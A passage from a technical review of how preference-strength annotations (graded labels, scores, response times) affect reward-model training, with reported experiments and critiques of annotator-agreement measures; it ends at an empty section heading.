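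However, the condition is about how many people prefer a response, and annotators usually report how much better it is. In the earlier example of two answers that differ only by a typo, everyone prefers the clean version, so the correct number is 1. Annotators who consider the difference small will mark "slightly better", and if that grade is worth 0.75, the reward gap settles at 1.10 no matter how many annotators there are. A developer who wants the gap to reflect strength of preference may prefer this outcome, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then have to predict other people's opinions, which may be harder.

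They call their assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a weight-guessing contest that Francis Galton described in 1907. The 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the true weight. Averaging cancelled the random errors in the guesses, but it doesn't cancel systematic errors. If everyone in the population likes long answers, the assumption can hold perfectly, and the reward model will learn to score long answers higher. The assumption fails if annotators pick winners fairly but use the top grade only for long ones.

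Their main experiment shows what grades are worth when the condition holds. A 27-billion-parameter reward model served as the teacher and supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset of about 80,000. They drew direction labels, three-grade labels and five-grade labels from those probabilities by a recipe that makes the average correct. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and averaged five runs. RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, was:

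| Training labels | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three grades | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Teacher's exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

In-distribution accuracy rose by at most half a point. The large out-of-distribution gains may be partly due to the teacher, which led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, since finer labels carry more information from the teacher. The direction labels were also sampled randomly from the teacher's probabilities, and judging by the losses in the experiment, perhaps a quarter of them contradicted the teacher's preference. Real direction labels may be cleaner, which would leave less room for improvement.

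A further test varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With up to 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy rose or fell by one or two points. Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the gaps between scores. A tie has a target of 0.5, so it penalises any gap. The Gemma model's loss, measured against the teacher's probabilities, fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. With only ties, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model that gives every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

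Liu and colleagues also consider replacing the original labels with probabilities from a trained model, called the teacher. This removes label noise but introduces the teacher's mistakes. They prove that the replacement does reduce noise if the teacher is right on average over all the teachers that random training data might have produced. But a developer normally has just one teacher, and its mistakes stay the same on every pass through the data.

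### Grades with learned thresholds

To learn the thresholds, Afsharrad and colleagues assume that annotators perceive the true reward gap plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and that they all grade it by the same thresholds. If all annotators say "much better" too readily, the top learned threshold moves down and the rewards needn't change.

That protection disappears when the inflation depends on the responses. Suppose annotators require a perceived gap of 3 before they mark a short winner "much better", but only 1 for a long winner. A shared threshold has to fall between the two. The model can then fit the remaining difference only by giving long answers higher rewards, which is the error that learned thresholds were meant to avoid.

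This model of grading implies a much smaller benefit than the best case in Liu and colleagues' theory. Under the logistic assumption, a direction label carries p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the gap, and an infinitely fine grade carries 1/3. In a large sample, the variance of the estimate is about one divided by the total information, so a graded label is worth at most 4/3 direction labels at an even split and about 1.6 at a 70% share. The five-grade example above, also at 70%, made one graded label worth about ten. The results differ because the ordinal regression model assumes that the grade and the direction both come from a single noisy impression, while the favourable five-grade example assumes that annotators can tell roughly how divided everyone else would be.

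Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method on human grades from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, with three base models and one random seed. The version with symmetric thresholds, where "much better" and "much worse" are equally far from zero, had the highest RewardBench average in three of the six combinations of dataset and base model. The scaled loss had the highest average in two and target probabilities in one, so the tests did not establish which loss is best.

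They compared the symmetric version with the plain Bradley-Terry loss in one of these settings, Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2. The symmetric version made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, against 433 for the plain loss. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell even more, from 3.83 to 0.50. The error count is better evidence, because the method penalises large thresholds and so keeps all gaps small, whether the ranking is right or wrong.

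Their figures also show overfitting to strength. The model predicted the exact grade, out of seven, for 60% of the training pairs but only 30% of the test pairs. On the test pairs it was within one grade 72.5% of the time. They also trained ordinary models with margins, weights or target probabilities and fitted thresholds afterwards. The best of these got the exact grade right for 16%. Much of what the first model learned about strength evidently did not carry over to the test pairs, yet it still ranked responses better than the model trained on direction alone.

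### Target probabilities from score differences

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* sets the target probability for a pair of responses to σ(γd), where d is the difference between their scores and γ is a constant. The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals γd, so training pushes each gap to be proportional to the score difference. This requires an evenly spaced scoring scale, on which the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much reward as the step from 9 to 10.

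The constant γ controls how far a given score difference moves the training target from 0.5. At γ = 0 every target is 0.5, and as γ grows the targets approach labels that record only which answer scored higher. Noisier scores need a smaller γ. If half the variance in the score differences is random error, the best linear prediction of the true difference is half the observed one, so γ should be half what it would be for perfect scores. Tuning γ on held-out pairs can find this smaller value, but a single constant can't correct for an annotator who uses a different scale or favours long answers.

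The experiments used two kinds of scores. In UltraFeedback, they are GPT-4's ratings of responses from 1 to 10. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), they are based on votes on Reddit replies. For a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO, the chosen γ was 1.1 for the GPT-4 ratings and 0.3 for the votes, so a one-point lead in GPT-4's rating becomes a target of 0.75 and a one-vote lead becomes a target of 0.57.

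Votes fit the assumption of even spacing badly. A two-vote lead gets a target of 0.65 whether the count is 142 to 140 or 3 to 1. Vote differences in the dataset reach 43,000, which would require a reward gap of 12,900. Differences that large do little damage, because their targets are practically direction labels.

Yet the improvement was larger with the votes. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers out of 10, ordinary DPO on the vote data lowered the Gemma model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while score-based targets raised it to 7.23. On the GPT-4 ratings, ordinary DPO reached 7.40 and score-based targets reached 7.53. This fits the weighting formula if the vote-based direction labels were poor, so that v was large. A 142 to 140 result is weak evidence about which reply is better, and the small lead shows that the evidence is weak. Because the annotation and the direction label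 come from the same votes here, the annotation helps mainly by showing which labels to doubt.

Two comparisons help separate the effect of the information in the scores from the general effect of softer targets. Giving every UltraFeedback pair the same softened target lowered the MT-bench score to 7.12, below that of ordinary DPO. Dropping pairs in which the preferred response had only a small lead helped on the vote data, where the best result was 7.08, but hurt on the GPT-4 ratings. These differences are somewhat uncertain because the reported results come from the checkpoint with the highest MT-bench score.

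Score-based targets raised the average RewardBench accuracy of separate reward models trained on UltraFeedback from 63.6% to 65.7% at 2 billion parameters and from 73.3% to 74.6% at 7 billion. The larger model gained five points on hard chat but lost six on reasoning.

### Scores against comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget might collect only scores and no comparisons. The variances above give a rough rule for when that pays. Let each score equal the true reward plus independent random error with standard deviation s. The difference between two scores then has variance 2s², while a comparison contributes a variance of about 1/(p(1 − p)) per label. Scoring both responses is more informative than comparing them once if

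2s² < 1/(p(1 − p))

Scoring both responses in an evenly matched pair is worth more than one comparison only if s is below 1.41, in the units of the reward model's scores. For a true gap of 2, the limit rises to 2.18. When the pair is evenly matched, scoring it is worth two comparisons at s = 1 and half of one at s = 2. These figures do not include annotation time, and two careful scores may take longer than one choice.

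It also ignores systematic errors in scores that a direct comparison avoids. If an annotator scores everything a point too high, the error cancels when the same person scores both responses, but it changes the difference between the scores when different people score them. Scores on a 0-to-4 scale must also be converted into reward units, and a mistake in the conversion doesn't average out.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds a coarse label of good, normal or bad for each response to ordinary comparisons. Its reward model assigns each response a probability distribution over whole-number ratings, and the probability that one response is preferred to another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. Training concentrates each response's distribution in the part of the scale that matches its label, which requires "good"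 to mean the same thing for every prompt.

Across four model sizes, the added labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points. RewardBench accuracy fell at every size, by up to 2.4 points, while the average of the other three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points. According to the paper, the other three are more trustworthy because some RewardBench material may have leaked into training data. Either way, the effect on ranking is small for an annotation that covers every response.

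### Large gaps and unconnected comparisons

Even accurate strength ratings can't make up for comparisons that nobody collected, because they only measure the gap within each compared pair. Suppose annotators compare the full Mont Blanc answer with the wrong one, and the bare answer with a rambling one, but never compare responses across the two pairs. If the model can score each response freely, adding five points to both the bare and the rambling answer leaves the training loss unchanged but can reverse the ranking of the full answer and the bare one.

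Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could learn, and compute

(average squared difference between their gaps on training comparisons) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt)

Connectivity λ is the lowest value this ratio can take. It is low if two reward functions can disagree strongly on test responses while almost agreeing on every training comparison. In the example above, λ is zero. For a reward that is linear in a response's features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it is low when the training comparisons hardly vary along some direction that matters in the test.

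They prove that, with high probability and for any threshold k above zero,

test accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true gap is at least k) − C/(k² · λ)

where C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with more data. The result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the model class contains the true reward. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, and C/λ is 0.1. The bound then guarantees 80% accuracy. If connectivity is ten times lower, the guarantee at that threshold disappears, although the gaps are as large as before.

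Pukdee and colleagues checked the idea on real data. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested each model on UltraFeedback, using labels from another reward model. The training datasets included HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety.

| Training data | Average learned reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
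|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest gaps but did better than the two datasets that had larger gaps and lower connectivity. We can't isolate the cause from four datasets, since they also differ in subject and label quality. Connectivity doesn't fully predict the order either, because PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did slightly better. In simulations with a known reward function, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the true gaps were large enough to learn.

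Absolute scores can supply a link that strength ratings can't. If one annotator scores the full answer and the bare one on the same scale, the scores provide some evidence about the gap between them, even though the comparisons provided none. In the weighting formula, v is infinite for that gap, so the best weight on the annotation is 1 even if the scores are very noisy. In practice, a language model usually has some evidence about the gap from similar responses to other prompts, which makes v finite and the best weight smaller.

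## How reliable strength annotations are

Researchers measure the consistency of strength annotations because they can't observe the true preference strength, and so can't measure errors directly. They check whether several annotators give the same answer, whether one annotator gives the same answer twice, or whether trained models reproduce the label.

### Agreement before and after filtering

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). They left out zero to discourage noncommittal answers, though annotators could declare both responses invalid.

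They report agreement as a quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa. For two annotators who rate the same pairs,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between their ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

"By chance" means that each annotator keeps the same overall mix of ratings but assigns them to pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Differences between ratings are squared, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts 36 times as much as one between +2 and +3.

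On the raw ratings, kappa was 0.489. If annotators used all six points equally often, the squared difference expected by chance would be 9.3. The actual squared difference would then average 4.8, which is a typical disagreement of about 2.2 points.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where those three still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rating rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, which they take as a sign of good reliability.

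But the same procedure would give a high kappa to people who answer at random. If three annotators each pick one of the six points by rolling a die, their raw kappa is zero. Their ratings span two points or less on 28% of pairs, and kappa on those pairs is 0.83. Dropping the near-ties raises it to 0.86. (These figures subtract the ratings as numbers. Counting steps between neighbouring points would give 0.76 and 0.77.) The rule also can't reject any pair that five people rated, since at least three of them must be on the same side, and three ratings on the same side are never more than two points apart.

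A kappa computed after filtering therefore measures agreement only on the ratings and pairs that were kept. It doesn't measure how reliable the next rating from the same annotators will be. Filtering may still improve the training data, because the remaining pairs probably have clearer winners.

Averaging also makes the final label more reliable than a single rating. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), one annotator's grade on a 0-to-4 scale had a reliability of 0.571 by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, while a panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.802. The standard formula predicts about the same value for the average of three annotators, but it assumes that their errors are independent.

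Comparable figures exist for other datasets, all of them quadratically weighted kappas:

| Annotation | Raw | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, five-point comparison | 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2, difference between two 1-to-5 scores | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, six-point comparison | 0.489 | 0.843, then 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, six-point comparison | – | 0.890 |

The first two come from *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators labelled each of about 10,000 pairs and could also declare a tie. The last comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor dataset of 40,476 pairs with the same filter. Agreement ranged from 0.857 on multilingual prompts to 0.897 on code. This analysis includes near-ties, so the comparable figure for the older dataset is 0.843, not 0.878.

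Annotators with a lower kappa weren't necessarily less careful. If a dataset contains few large differences in quality, ratings vary less, so less disagreement is expected by chance and the same errors produce a lower kappa.

Not all disagreement between annotators is error. *Diverging Preferences* sorted disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% and 24%.

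### Separating strength from direction

Weighted kappa mixes disagreement about which response is better with disagreement about how much better it is. Two annotators who mark +1 and +3 agree on the winner, while two who mark −1 and +1 do not. Both pairs differ by two points, so a penalty based on the difference between ratings is the same for both.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated a preference, for each level of strength they had first given it. Participants compared two answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first marked it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had marked it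 "slightly better".

That pattern fits the argument for the scaled loss, which depends on strong preferences being wrong less often. But with so few pairs, a difference of 15 points could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, the benefit is small. If every failure to repeat counts as an error, 32% of the labels are wrong, and weights of 1 and 3 would lower their share of the total weight only to 29%. The retest also did not count changes in strength, so it doesn't show how often "much better" became "slightly better" three days later.

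Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the strength that some annotators report predicts which response another annotator prefers. They held out one rating at a time from HelpSteer3-Preference and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on which response was better. The held-out annotator agreed with the others in 96.35% of 3,236 cases when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was above 1.5.

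The perfect score follows from HelpSteer3-Preference's filter, which keeps only pairs whose three closest ratings span at most two points. If two annotators mark +2 and a third marks −1, the span is three and the filter removes the pair. The only reversal that can pass is one slight preference against two slight preferences in the other direction. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their rates hold only where the remaining annotators agree, but the filter is a more serious problem. The same test on unfiltered ratings would be informative.

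### Where the errors come from

Whole groups of annotators can differ in how they use a rating scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings of general, science and code prompts cluster near −2 and +2, while ratings of multilingual prompts cluster near zero. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and code prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where ratings cluster near zero, so the company alone can't explain the pattern. The prompts may matter more, since HelpSteer2-Preference and the multilingual set draw their prompts from the same collection.

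An individual annotator's use of the scale can drift too. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that annotators may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. Sorting ratings by annotator doesn't remove this error.

The order of the responses is another possible source of noise. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. Slight preferences account for 3.7 of those points, as we would expect if order mainly affects close decisions. But the gap may also exist because stronger language models wrote more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would separate the two explanations.

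Response times have a more basic problem, since deciding takes up only a small part of the time the software records. Kaufmann and colleagues note that annotator speed and task complexity both affect response times. In MultiPref, the logged time covers a whole form, including questions about narrower preferences and about strength. Differences in reading time can also hide differences in decision time. An average HelpSteer3-Preference item has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, roughly 1,000 words in all, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The conversation's length has a standard deviation of about 600 words, or more than two minutes of reading, while a hard choice might take a few seconds longer than an easy one. Grouping items by length would help, but only if annotators read everything.

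Language models used as graders have their own biases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites position effects of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models from 2023, far above the 5.1 points among its human annotators. Graders may also favour certain kinds of content. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic graders chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did, even when given the users' personal information. A language model asked directly for a verdict matched the users' clear preferences 59.6% of the time.

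The choice of scale affects these graders as well. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a panel of twelve people with a panel of six language models and found that the two agreed most closely on a 0-to-5 scale. Agreement among the language models was almost perfect across all tasks combined, because tasks with clear-cut answers dominated the overall figure. On open-ended tests of quality, such as MT-bench, their agreement dropped sharply, while the human panel stayed consistent.

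### Best-worst choices against ratings

Annotators can avoid numerical scales by making only comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested this by collecting judgments of how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In the first method, twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. In the second, called best-worst scaling, annotators saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. If they pick A as the most positive and D as the most negative, that settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, all except B against C. A term's score is the share of times annotators picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative.

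Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing the annotations into two halves, computing scores from each half and correlating the two rankings. With the same number of annotations, best-worst scaling reached a correlation of 0.98 and ratings reached 0.95. Best-worst scaling needed only about 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95. The difference was largest on confusing items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", best-worst scaling reached 0.79 and ratings reached 0.17.

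The raters also rated 180 terms twice, from minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases the same person gave a different rating, and the average change was 1.27 points. Changes became more common as the interval grew.

Agreement between annotators is the wrong test of reliability for best-worst scaling. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that if annotators can't consistently say which of two words is more intense, the words get similar scores, as intended. Disagreement on close pairs is useful for the same reason when training with the Bradley-Terry loss, as long as the training data preserve it.

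It is uncertain how far the advantage carries over to chatbot answers. Reading four long answers may take several minutes, much longer than reading four words, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure effort. In the raw HelpSteer2 figures, direct comparisons also had higher agreement than differences between separate scores, with a kappa of 0.489 versus 0.389. However, the two annotations use different scales, so part of that gap may come from how kappa is calculated.

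### Finding doubtful labels with an ensemble

Most preference datasets have only one direction label per pair, so there are no repeated judgements to compare. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reward models to look for doubtful labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten models on the same labels in different random orders and averaged the models' reward gaps for each pair. They call this average the preference strength, although no annotator rated strength.

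For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning the models gave a higher average score to the response the annotator had rejected, even after training on that label. In one such pair, about how to study for a test, the annotator had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap was −5.86.

To check the estimate, they sorted the validation pairs by average gap, divided them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to label them.

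| Group of 500 pairs | Original labels that match GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Highest average gap | 95.6% |
| Average gap near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest average gap | 16.4% |

If GPT-4 is always right, reversing every label in the lowest group corrects 418 labels and makes 82 wrong. Reversing the labels with strengths near zero would barely improve accuracy.

They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two got about half the pairs right. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths improved accuracy. The model trained on the highest tenth wasn't the best, since its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting.

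The ensemble can find labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, but a conflicting label isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose 70% of people prefer one kind of answer and each pair has a single label. About 30% of the labels will favour the other kind, and an accurate reward model will give all of those a negative gap. These labels honestly report what the annotators preferred and keep the learned gap at 0.85, whereas reversing them would make the preference look unanimous.

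The ten models also learn any bias that dominates the labels. If most annotators favour long answers, all ten models will tend to do so, and the ensemble will flag a careful annotator's choice of a short, correct answer. Changing the order of the training data for each model helps average out random differences between training runs, but it doesn't remove this bias.

The check against GPT-4 can't rule that out. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) treat GPT-4's labels as true human preferences in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the published version of the work. They concede that GPT-4 is imperfect but argue that the strong correlation still makes the estimate useful. But if GPT-4 and the reward models both favour long answers, their agreement will overstate how many flagged labels are wrong.

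### Biases that annotators share

Annotators can agree closely because they are right or because they make the same mistake. If they all wrongly believe that water boils at 100 °C on Mont Blanc and mark that answer "much better", they agree perfectly on which answer is better and by how much.

Agreement among language models can be particularly misleading because they may have learned from similar text. In *TaP* (2025), language models that labelled 300 pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the agreement among human annotators, but this consistency doesn't make them better judges. Comparing a language model with an averaged human score can also mislead. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that a model can agree with the average of two experts more closely than the experts agree with each other, simply because averaging removes some of the experts' individual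 variation.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides some evidence of a bias that human annotators share. Three language models graded responses from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a collection of public votes on chatbot answers. In every dataset, all three rated the responses people preferred as more agreeable than the ones they rejected. If people reward flattery, collecting more of their labels will only measure that preference more precisely. The graders disagreed much more about when agreeableness becomes a fault, with one flagging inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of responses and another in 30.6%. Because all three are language models, they could also share a mistaken idea of what counts as agreeable.

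Asking the same person a question again doesn't show whether different annotators are rating the same quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may pass every retest even though their ratings measure different things.

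Inconsistent annotators can also bias the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from two datasets of human ratings, average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random errors should mostly have cancelled out, so removing them should have changed the averages little. The people removed may also have held different views from the rest, in which case part of the shift comes from discarding real opinions. Consistency checks can't distinguish biased errors from real disagreement without an outside reference, such as a fact the annotators could have looked up.

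## Experiments that corrupt or shuffle the extra signal

Researchers can measure how much harm annotation errors do by corrupting an annotation on purpose. Agreement between annotators doesn't measure this harm. In these experiments, researchers keep the pairs, direction labels and training settings the same and make only the annotation worse. If accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, the corrupted annotation is the cause. Comparing a well-annotated dataset with a badly annotated one is less conclusive, because the datasets also differ in prompts, responses and annotators.

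The simplest way to corrupt strength ratings is to shuffle them at random across pairs. The dataset contains as many "much better" ratings as before, but a rating no longer carries any information about its pair. The drop in accuracy from the run with the original ratings to the shuffled run measures how much the information in the ratings helps. The drop from the run with the plain Bradley-Terry loss to the shuffled run measures how much it hurts to rely on meaningless ratings. An annotation helps overall only if the first drop is larger than the second.

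### Simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues ran this test on simulated data, where they knew the true rewards. Each simulated answer was a list of 20 random numbers, and a neural network with random weights computed its true reward. The reward model was a smaller network. It trained on 50 pairs of answers for 200 gradient steps, using all 50 pairs in each step, and then predicted the choices on 200 new pairs. They repeated this 100 times for each method.

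The experiments used three kinds of simulated annotator. The first always picks the better answer, in 10/(d + 1) units of time, where d is the size of the true gap. The second chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and its response times vary randomly around the same average. The third follows a drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches the threshold for one of the answers. A larger gap makes evidence build up faster, so easy choices tend to be quick and correct. The second and third kinds each choose wrongly about 8% of the time.

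The pairs are divided among five annotators, and each annotator's times are multiplied by a different speed factor. Each factor is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. About one annotator in eight has a factor below 0.5, and about one in nine has a factor above 5. Real annotators' speeds probably differ less.

The ranking method sorts each annotator's comparisons from quickest to slowest and trains on the order. An ungrouped version sorts all 50 comparisons together. The regression assumes that times follow 10/(d + 1) and ignores the speed factors. Accuracy on new pairs, in per cent, was:

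| Training method | No choice errors | Bradley-Terry choices | Drift-diffusion choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, no times | 77.7 | 76.9 | 76.3 |
| Ranking, grouped by annotator | 82.1 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Ranking, ungrouped | 73.3 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| Ranking, shuffled times | 69.0 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Regression | 64.2 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Regression, shuffled times | 56.5 | 57.9 | 67.1 |

Grouped ranking reached the plain loss's final accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. It led by only 1.4 points on the drift-diffusion data, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. On every dataset, regression did worse than using no times at all.

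Kaufmann and colleagues describe the ungrouped version as slightly above the baseline, but in their tables it is 4 to 6 points below. They also treat the shuffled ranking's better-than-chance accuracy as a sign of robustness. The plain loss is a more useful comparison than chance, and the shuffled ranking with all 50 pairs was less accurate than the plain loss with 25.

On the data without choice errors, accuracy was 13.1 points higher with real response times than with shuffled ones. Shuffled times lowered accuracy by 8.7 points compared with using no times, so the net gain from real times was 4.4 points. On the drift-diffusion data, the two differences were 10.5 and 9.1 points, for a net gain of 1.4. If accuracy fell in proportion to the share of times shuffled, the gain would disappear after shuffling about a third of the times in the first case and an eighth in the second. This is only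 a rough guide, because the researchers didn't test partial shuffling of the simulated times.

They also measured how well each model learned preference strength by correlating the sizes of the true and learned gaps over random pairs. On the data without choice errors, the model trained with the plain loss reached a correlation of 0.53, so it had learned a good deal about strength from direction labels alone. Grouped ranking raised the correlation to 0.67, while ungrouped ranking lowered it to 0.42, shuffled ranking to 0.27 and regression to 0.23.

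### Why the order survives a change of speed

The regression fails because it treats differences between annotators as differences between preferences. For example, suppose three annotators each compare two pairs, with true gaps of 1 and 4. The typical annotator has a speed factor of 1, the slow one 3 and the fast one 0.2. Inverting the assumed formula shows what a regression learns from their times, which is an implied gap of 10/time − 1.

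| Annotator | Time at gap 1 | Time at gap 4 | Implied gap, true gap 1 | Implied gap, true gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Slow | 15 | 6 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fast | 1 | 0.4 | 9 | 24 |

The formula gives the right gaps for the typical annotator. For the slow annotator, it makes a strong preference look weaker than the typical annotator's slight one. It also can't produce a time of 15, because even a gap of zero should take only 10. The wrong assumption about time therefore damages a correct direction label. If the regression accepts the implied gap of −0.33, it trains the model to score the rejected answer higher, and if it stops at zero, it trains the model to score both answers equally.

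The fast annotator causes a different problem when the loss is the squared error of the gap. A target of 24 for a true gap of 4 adds far more to the loss than any error in the slow annotator's data, so the model mostly fits the fast annotator's speed. The slow annotator's data dominates instead if the loss is the squared error of the time.

Ranking decision times within each annotator's work avoids all of this. Each of the three annotators decides faster when the preference is strong than when it is slight, and multiplying both times by the same factor doesn't change that order. Neither does any other distortion that keeps quicker decisions ahead of slower ones, so the developer doesn't need to know the formula.

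Sorting all six comparisons together brings back the speed problem. The fast annotator's slight preference, at 1, then ranks above the other two annotators' strong ones, at 2 and 6. The pooled order gets three of the nine pairs of a strong and a slight preference wrong, while a random order would get half wrong on average. This fits the ungrouped version's position between grouped and shuffled ranking.

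Kaufmann and colleagues then removed the speed differences, so that every annotator had the same factor.

| Training method, equal speeds | No choice errors | Bradley-Terry choices | Drift-diffusion choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, no times | 77.2 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Ranking, grouped | 81.5 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Ranking, shuffled times | 69.3 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Regression | 83.2 | 81.8 | 76.3 |
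| Regression, shuffled times | 73.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 |

Regression now beats ranking on the two datasets whose times follow its formula, because it uses the sizes of the time differences, not just their order. On the drift-diffusion data, where the formula is wrong, regression performs about as well as the plain loss. So the inaccurate formula removed most of the benefit, but the speed differences caused the large drops in performance.

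Ranking is also less robust than regression to pure noise when speeds are equal. Shuffling leaves ranking 7 to 8 points below the plain loss, compared with 3 to 5 for regression. Ranking protects against a distorted scale, but it does not necessarily protect against random error.

### What a wrong order does to training

The loss itself explains why a meaningless order is so costly. With 50 pairs and five annotators, a ranking contains about ten comparisons, with the artificial item of gap zero at the bottom. At the start of training all the gaps are close to zero, so each item is about equally likely to be the next pick. Under the plain loss, every comparison would then push its gap in the right direction with a strength of 0.50. Under the ranking loss, the push on the comparison in position i is

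1 − (1/11 + 1/10 + … + 1/(12 − i))

The top comparison gets a push of 0.91. The last three get −0.19, −0.52 and −1.02, so the loss initially pushes their gaps towards the wrong answer, even though their direction labels are correct.

This does little damage if those three really are the weakest preferences, because their gaps should end up small. It also corrects itself as training goes on, since a bottom comparison with a gap of zero gets a push of 0.37 in the right direction once the other nine gaps have reached 3. But shuffled times can put a clear preference at the bottom and a near-tie at the top. The average push over the ten positions is only 0.20 at the start, so the direction of the preferences has less influence than under the plain loss, while the random order adds large pushes.

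Longer rankings make this worse, which may be why more data hardly helped the shuffled version. Going from 25 pairs to 50 improved results by 5 to 7 points with the plain loss, but by only 1 to 3 with shuffled rankings. The extra pairs added more correct direction labels but also doubled the length of the meaningless rankings. Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar effect of length when they shuffled real agreement scores.

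They also added noise in simulated control tasks, where a reward model compares short stretches of movement by a virtual robot or car. This test is harder to interpret because they added the noise to the underlying rewards, then derived both direction and strength from the result. In a swimming task, strength was least useful when direction was least reliable. Ranking by strength raised accuracy from 94.8% to 97.9% without noise, but only from 71.4% to 71.6% when the noise was half as large as the natural spread of rewards. Agents trained on these reward models varied too much in performance over five runs to show whether noise removes the benefit there too.

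### Flipping the labels for relative strength

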